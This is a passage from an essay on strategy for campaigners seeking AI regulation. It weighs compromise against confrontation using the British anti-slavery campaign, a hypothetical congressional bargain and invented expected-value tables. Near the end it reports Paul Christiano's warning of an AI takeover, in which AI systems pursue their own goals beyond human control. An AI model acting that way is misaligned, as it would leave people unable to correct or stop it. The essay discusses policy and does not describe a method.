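Another argument is that officials respond to modest requests by granting something that sounds like the demand, waiting for attention to fade, and then carrying on as before or reversing the concession, as Congress did with the nuclear freeze. Insiders' victories on AI have been similarly fragile. Biden's executive order has been revoked, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act.

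Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager, who now advises Guardrails Alliance, applies the populist left's view of corporations to AI. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that any law that greatly reduces the risk of extinction must also reduce the companies' profits. It concludes that campaigners should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to support real limits, and should stop dividing the industry into good and bad companies.

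Companies' pursuit of profit doesn't rule out their support for regulation. They can want a rule that costs them money if it costs their rivals at least as much, which is the idea behind the conditional pause. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that campaigns for safety rules. Leaders who treat every company as an enemy can't use one company's public promises against another. But they have to expect a company's support to disappear when a rule would hurt it more than its competitors.

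Confrontation in this sense means refusing weak bargains. It does not require anyone to break the law. Lawbreaking wins attention but may not help moderates.

### What the British abolitionists combined

Campaigners do not have to choose one approach permanently. The small group behind the British campaign against the slave trade included former slaves, members of Parliament, lawyers and religious leaders. According to Transformer, they combined pressure on lawmakers with growing popular support.

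The two parts of the campaign took turns leading it. In 1792 supporters sent Parliament more than 500 petitions, and the House of Commons responded by voting to end the slave trade "gradually", a word that Henry Dundas, a senior minister, had persuaded members to insert. The House of Lords then let the matter drop. This is a strong example for the view that governments absorb protesters' demands.

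The public campaign then collapsed. Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, the government began suppressing radical societies, and opponents could link a popular movement for liberty to the enemy. For about a decade the cause depended on William Wilberforce and a few allies in Parliament, who lost vote after vote.

The breakthrough came from James Stephen, a maritime lawyer who noticed that British ships were carrying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies. In 1806 abolitionists backed a bill to stop this trade, presenting it as a way to weaken the enemy. The bill made much of the British slave trade illegal before the trade's defenders had organised against it. The next year the Commons voted for complete abolition by 283 to 16.

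Stephen's bill supports Leicht's side of the argument as an example of insiders succeeding without mass protest. But the petitions had already persuaded much of the country and committed many politicians to the principle. Insiders also kept the campaign alive for the 14 years between the petitions and the bill by continuing to work when protest became impossible. AI campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years do not have that long. They could still copy the division of labour, with experts preparing a bill that Congress could pass quickly if an accident or a change of government made that possible.

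### A weak law in exchange for ending protests

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 congressional leaders offer a bargain to the head of the largest campaign for a pause. They will pass a federal AI law if the campaign ends its protests. The offer is invented, but the law is based on a real draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main terms:

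- Developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing severe risks.
- Licensed independent auditors must check every six months that each developer is following its plan.
- Violations can cost up to $1 million each per day.
- States may not regulate how companies build AI systems, though they may still regulate how people use them.
- The audits and the restriction on states expire after three years unless Congress renews them.

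Under these terms, a company could keep training more powerful models as long as it followed its own plan. The leader also cannot deliver everything Congress wants, because the campaign can cancel its own marches but does not control Pull the Plug or a town fighting a data centre.

A leader who avoids mass politics would judge the law on its merits and probably accept it after some amendment. Leicht's plan starts with transparency rules, then has independent auditors check companies' promises, and then adds narrow laws to fix the problems they find. The draft law would provide both the transparency rules and the auditors. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, advised against passing it as it stood but said that a version with a narrower restriction on states and stronger federal powers would be an "excellent first step". But Congress made this offer to stop protests, and without them,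 a leader would probably not have received it.

A bridge-building leader would first consult the allies. Unions would notice that the draft funds research into AI's effect on jobs but gives workers little protection. Conservatives who defend states' rights and many state officials would dislike the restriction on states. Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026) rejected an earlier White House proposal because it would have overridden state laws "without meaningful guardrails". The Obernolte and Trahan draft does contain guardrails, so the coalition would probably make a counter-offer that keeps the audits and removes the restriction. Congress could then try to split the coalition by giving the unions or the parents' groups what they want.

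A confrontational leader would refuse. Protest is the campaign's only leverage, and the law would close state legislatures to the campaign for three years. This leader would think audits make the public feel safe while the dangerous work continues. But if the leader refuses, the law may fail, and companies would then face neither audits nor a pause.

### How the answer changes with time

This decision depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Suppose the weak law would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 10%, and a strong law with the power to halt training would cut it by 50%. Refusing the bargain means holding out for the strong law.

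If dangerous systems are two years away, there is hardly any time to win a strong law, so we assume a 5% chance of success. If they are ten years away, the campaign would have three presidential elections in which to win a strong law, so we assume a 30% chance. Ending the protests would reduce that chance to, say, 10%. The weak law would expire in 2030, seven years before the dangerous systems arrive, so we assume an even chance that Congress keeps it in force.

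| | Danger in two years | Danger in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept: value of the weak law** | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| **Accept: chance of a strong law later** | About 0 | 0.10 × 50 = 5 |
| **Accept: total** | 10 | 10 |
| **Refuse: chance of a strong law** | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 0.30 × 50 = 15 |

On these invented figures, a leader who expects danger in two years should accept the weak law, and one who expects it in ten should refuse. That may seem backwards, since people with the shortest timelines are often the least willing to compromise. They could justify refusing if they think audits would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because the law would then be worth nothing.

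The ten-year result depends on how hard it is to restart a movement. If ending the protests reduced the chance of a strong law only from 30% to 25%, accepting would be worth 5 + 12.5 = 17.5, more than refusing. The antiwar movement is a warning that crowds may not come back, though PauseAI's surge of volunteers in September 2026 suggests that a new scare could bring them back quickly.

| Strategy | Danger in two years | Danger in ten years |
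|---|---|---|
| **Avoid mass politics** | Accept, and press for a power to halt training | Accept, and use the audits to design later laws |
| **Build bridges** | Accept if the main allies agree, since there is no time to find more | Make a counter-offer and keep the coalition together for 2028 |
| **Confront** | Refuse unless the law can stop a training run | Refuse and keep building |

The leader can also propose different terms. The campaign could suspend national marches until the first audits come out, rather than end protests for good, and keep its local groups meeting. It could ask Congress to add a power to stop training when auditors find a serious danger. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* identifies the lack of such a power as the main gap in Leicht's plan, because auditors might find a system too dangerous and nobody would have the authority to act.

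### A 2030 target and a three-year warning

Irreplaceable wants binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. In a public lecture on 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be powerless to stop them. His three years end about seven weeks before Irreplaceable's rules would begin.

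Christiano said that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He expected a lower figure in practice but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He stressed that any number was a personal opinion, because nobody has a model or a set of past cases to calculate it from. Two months earlier, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he sounded more alarmed and had raised the probability he gave to AI progress continuing to accelerate from 50% to about two-thirds.

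The September figures show how much a 2030 target leaves out. Rules that begin in January 2030 could do nothing about a 15% risk that falls before September 2029. If the risk after the first year is spread evenly over the next two, it grows by about 0.46 percentage points a month:

(15 − 4) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.46

If a law took effect in January 2028, about 6 points of that risk would have passed and about 9 would remain. A weak law that cut those 9 points by a tenth would remove nearly one percentage point, while a perfect law in 2030 would remove none of them.

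Anyone who accepts Christiano's warning therefore has good reason to favour strategies that can work before 2029. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and a new coalition takes years to build. Christiano's proposals range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions to stop later if they must. His proposals on transparency and standards overlap with the early steps in Leicht's plan, although the two disagree about how dangerous the current path is.

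A leader who planned only for the next three years would make the opposite mistake. Christiano's September estimate still left an 85% chance of no catastrophic loss of control by autumn 2029. A movement that had exhausted its volunteers by then, or had told the public that disaster was certain, would be weaker and less credible in the years when it might still be needed. Irreplaceable's slow plan makes sense for those years, provided someone else is working on what Congress and the companies could do before then.
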